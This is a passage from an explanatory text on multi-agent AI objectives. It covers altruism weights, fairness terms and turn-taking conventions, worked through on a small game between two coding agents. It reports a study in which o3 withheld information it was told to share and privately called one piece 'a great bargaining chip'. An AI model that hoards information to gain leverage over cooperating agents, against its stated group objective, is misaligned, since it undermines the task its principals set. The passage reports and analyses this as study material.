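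A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking for what it needed and sending what others asked for. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the replies.

| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
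| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

With automatic replies, o3 did nearly as well as the simple program, so it could do the tasks. Without them, it failed because it didn't send information when asked. Its private notes referred to one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game didn't require bargaining.

Since sending was free, an agent with any altruism weight above 0 would have sent everything. Telling a model to maximise the group's revenue therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act like a full altruist, or even a slight one. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output to about half the maximum. Spelling out the best policy raised o3's output by 83%. Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared, improved by 6% when given the policy and did slightly worse with the bonus.

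All the models in this study date from 2025, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

### Checking an objective on a small game

A designer can catch some of these problems by working through a small game before training any agents. Suppose two coding agents, A and B, share a server for testing software. For each job, an agent can run its tests or wait. If both run their tests, the server slows down and each gets a payoff of 3. If only one does, it gets 8, and the other gets 1 from seeing the results. If neither does, both get 0.

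| | B runs | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A runs | 3, 3 | 8, 1 |
| A holds | 1, 8 | 0, 0 |

Start by listing the equilibria without any sharing. Running is dominant for selfish agents, so both run and the total is 6.

The next step is to add the prosocial term. When the altruism weight is above 2/5, holding is the best reply to a partner that runs. Two full altruists have two equilibria in which only one agent runs, for a total payoff of 9, and one in which each runs three quarters of the time, for an average total of 6.75. Sharing therefore raises the total payoff in every equilibrium here, but the agents now have to settle who runs. In the exam game, the same step would have revealed the new equilibrium in which nobody studies.

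A fairness term needs the same check. If it multiplies the two agents' payoffs for each job, the score is 9 when both run and 8 when only one does, so the agents go back to running together. If it instead multiplies their average payoffs over many jobs, taking turns scores 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* applies its fairness objective to long-run rewards and criticises methods that account only for the present moment.

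This part of the check is arithmetic, and the evidence that learning agents follow it is mixed. The stag hunters followed it fairly well, but the seven agents in Cleanup didn't find the best plan even though they shared its full value.

The next option is to use uneven weights. If A is a full altruist and B's weight is below 2/5, B always runs and A always holds. The total is 9, but A gets only 1. A selfish newcomer would do the same to any full altruist it met. Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments give some support for uneven weights in stag hunts, where they did little harm. But Brown proved that altruists among selfish drivers can lower total welfare.

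Uneven weights also matter if each agent belongs to a different company. If both companies choose full altruists that take turns, each company gets an average of 4.5 per job. If one switches to a selfish agent, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. If both switch, each gets 3. The companies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose objectives, although neither agent would face one. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a company can gain by making its agent prosocial, whatever the other company does.

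Now add a convention, such as A running on odd-numbered jobs and B on even-numbered ones, and repeat the check.

| Agents | What they do | Average payoffs (A, B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both full altruists, same turn order | Take turns | 4.5, 4.5 | 9 |
| Both full altruists, opposite turn orders | Both run on half the jobs and hold on the rest | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 |
| A keeps to its turns, B is selfish | B always runs, A runs on half the jobs | 2, 5.5 | 7.5 |

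When both agents use the same turn order, neither has a reason to break the convention if its weight is above 2/5. The worst result of the check is in the second row, where two full altruists with opposite turn orders get half as much as two selfish agents, because each follows a sensible rule that the other doesn't share. Team reasoning wouldn't prevent this, since the two turn orders are equally good. The convention therefore needs to be public, and agents need a fallback, such as always running, for partners that may not know it.

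This step has the most direct evidence. A fixed order ended the deadlocks in DPBench, though only in 20 games with one model. Hayler and colleagues' shared rule helped models fall back on a safe choice when they had no convention.

The third row requires a way to deal with agents that ignore the convention. A could threaten never to hold again for an agent that runs out of turn. A selfish B would gain 2 by breaking the convention once but get only 3 per job from then on, so it would follow the convention if its discount factor were at least 0.4. But a full altruist wouldn't carry out this threat, because the total is 9 if it holds and only 6 if it runs.

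One solution is to make an agent's altruism depend on how the other agent behaves. In Kong, Huang and colleagues' *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent estimates how much its partners' actions have helped it and shares more of its reward with the partners that help more. If A's weight on B fell below 2/5 whenever B broke the rule, running would become A's best reply, and the threat would be credible. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, agents that learned this way cooperated more than half the time, which is some evidence for the method, though not for this particular threat.

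A also has to find out what kind of agent B is, and B's behaviour can be misleading. If A always holds, B will always run, whether it is selfish or a full altruist, because running is the best reply either way. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching agents in several different groups can reveal values that watching them in one group may not. Pairing B with an agent that always runs would help here, because a selfish B would keep running while a full altruist would learn to hold.
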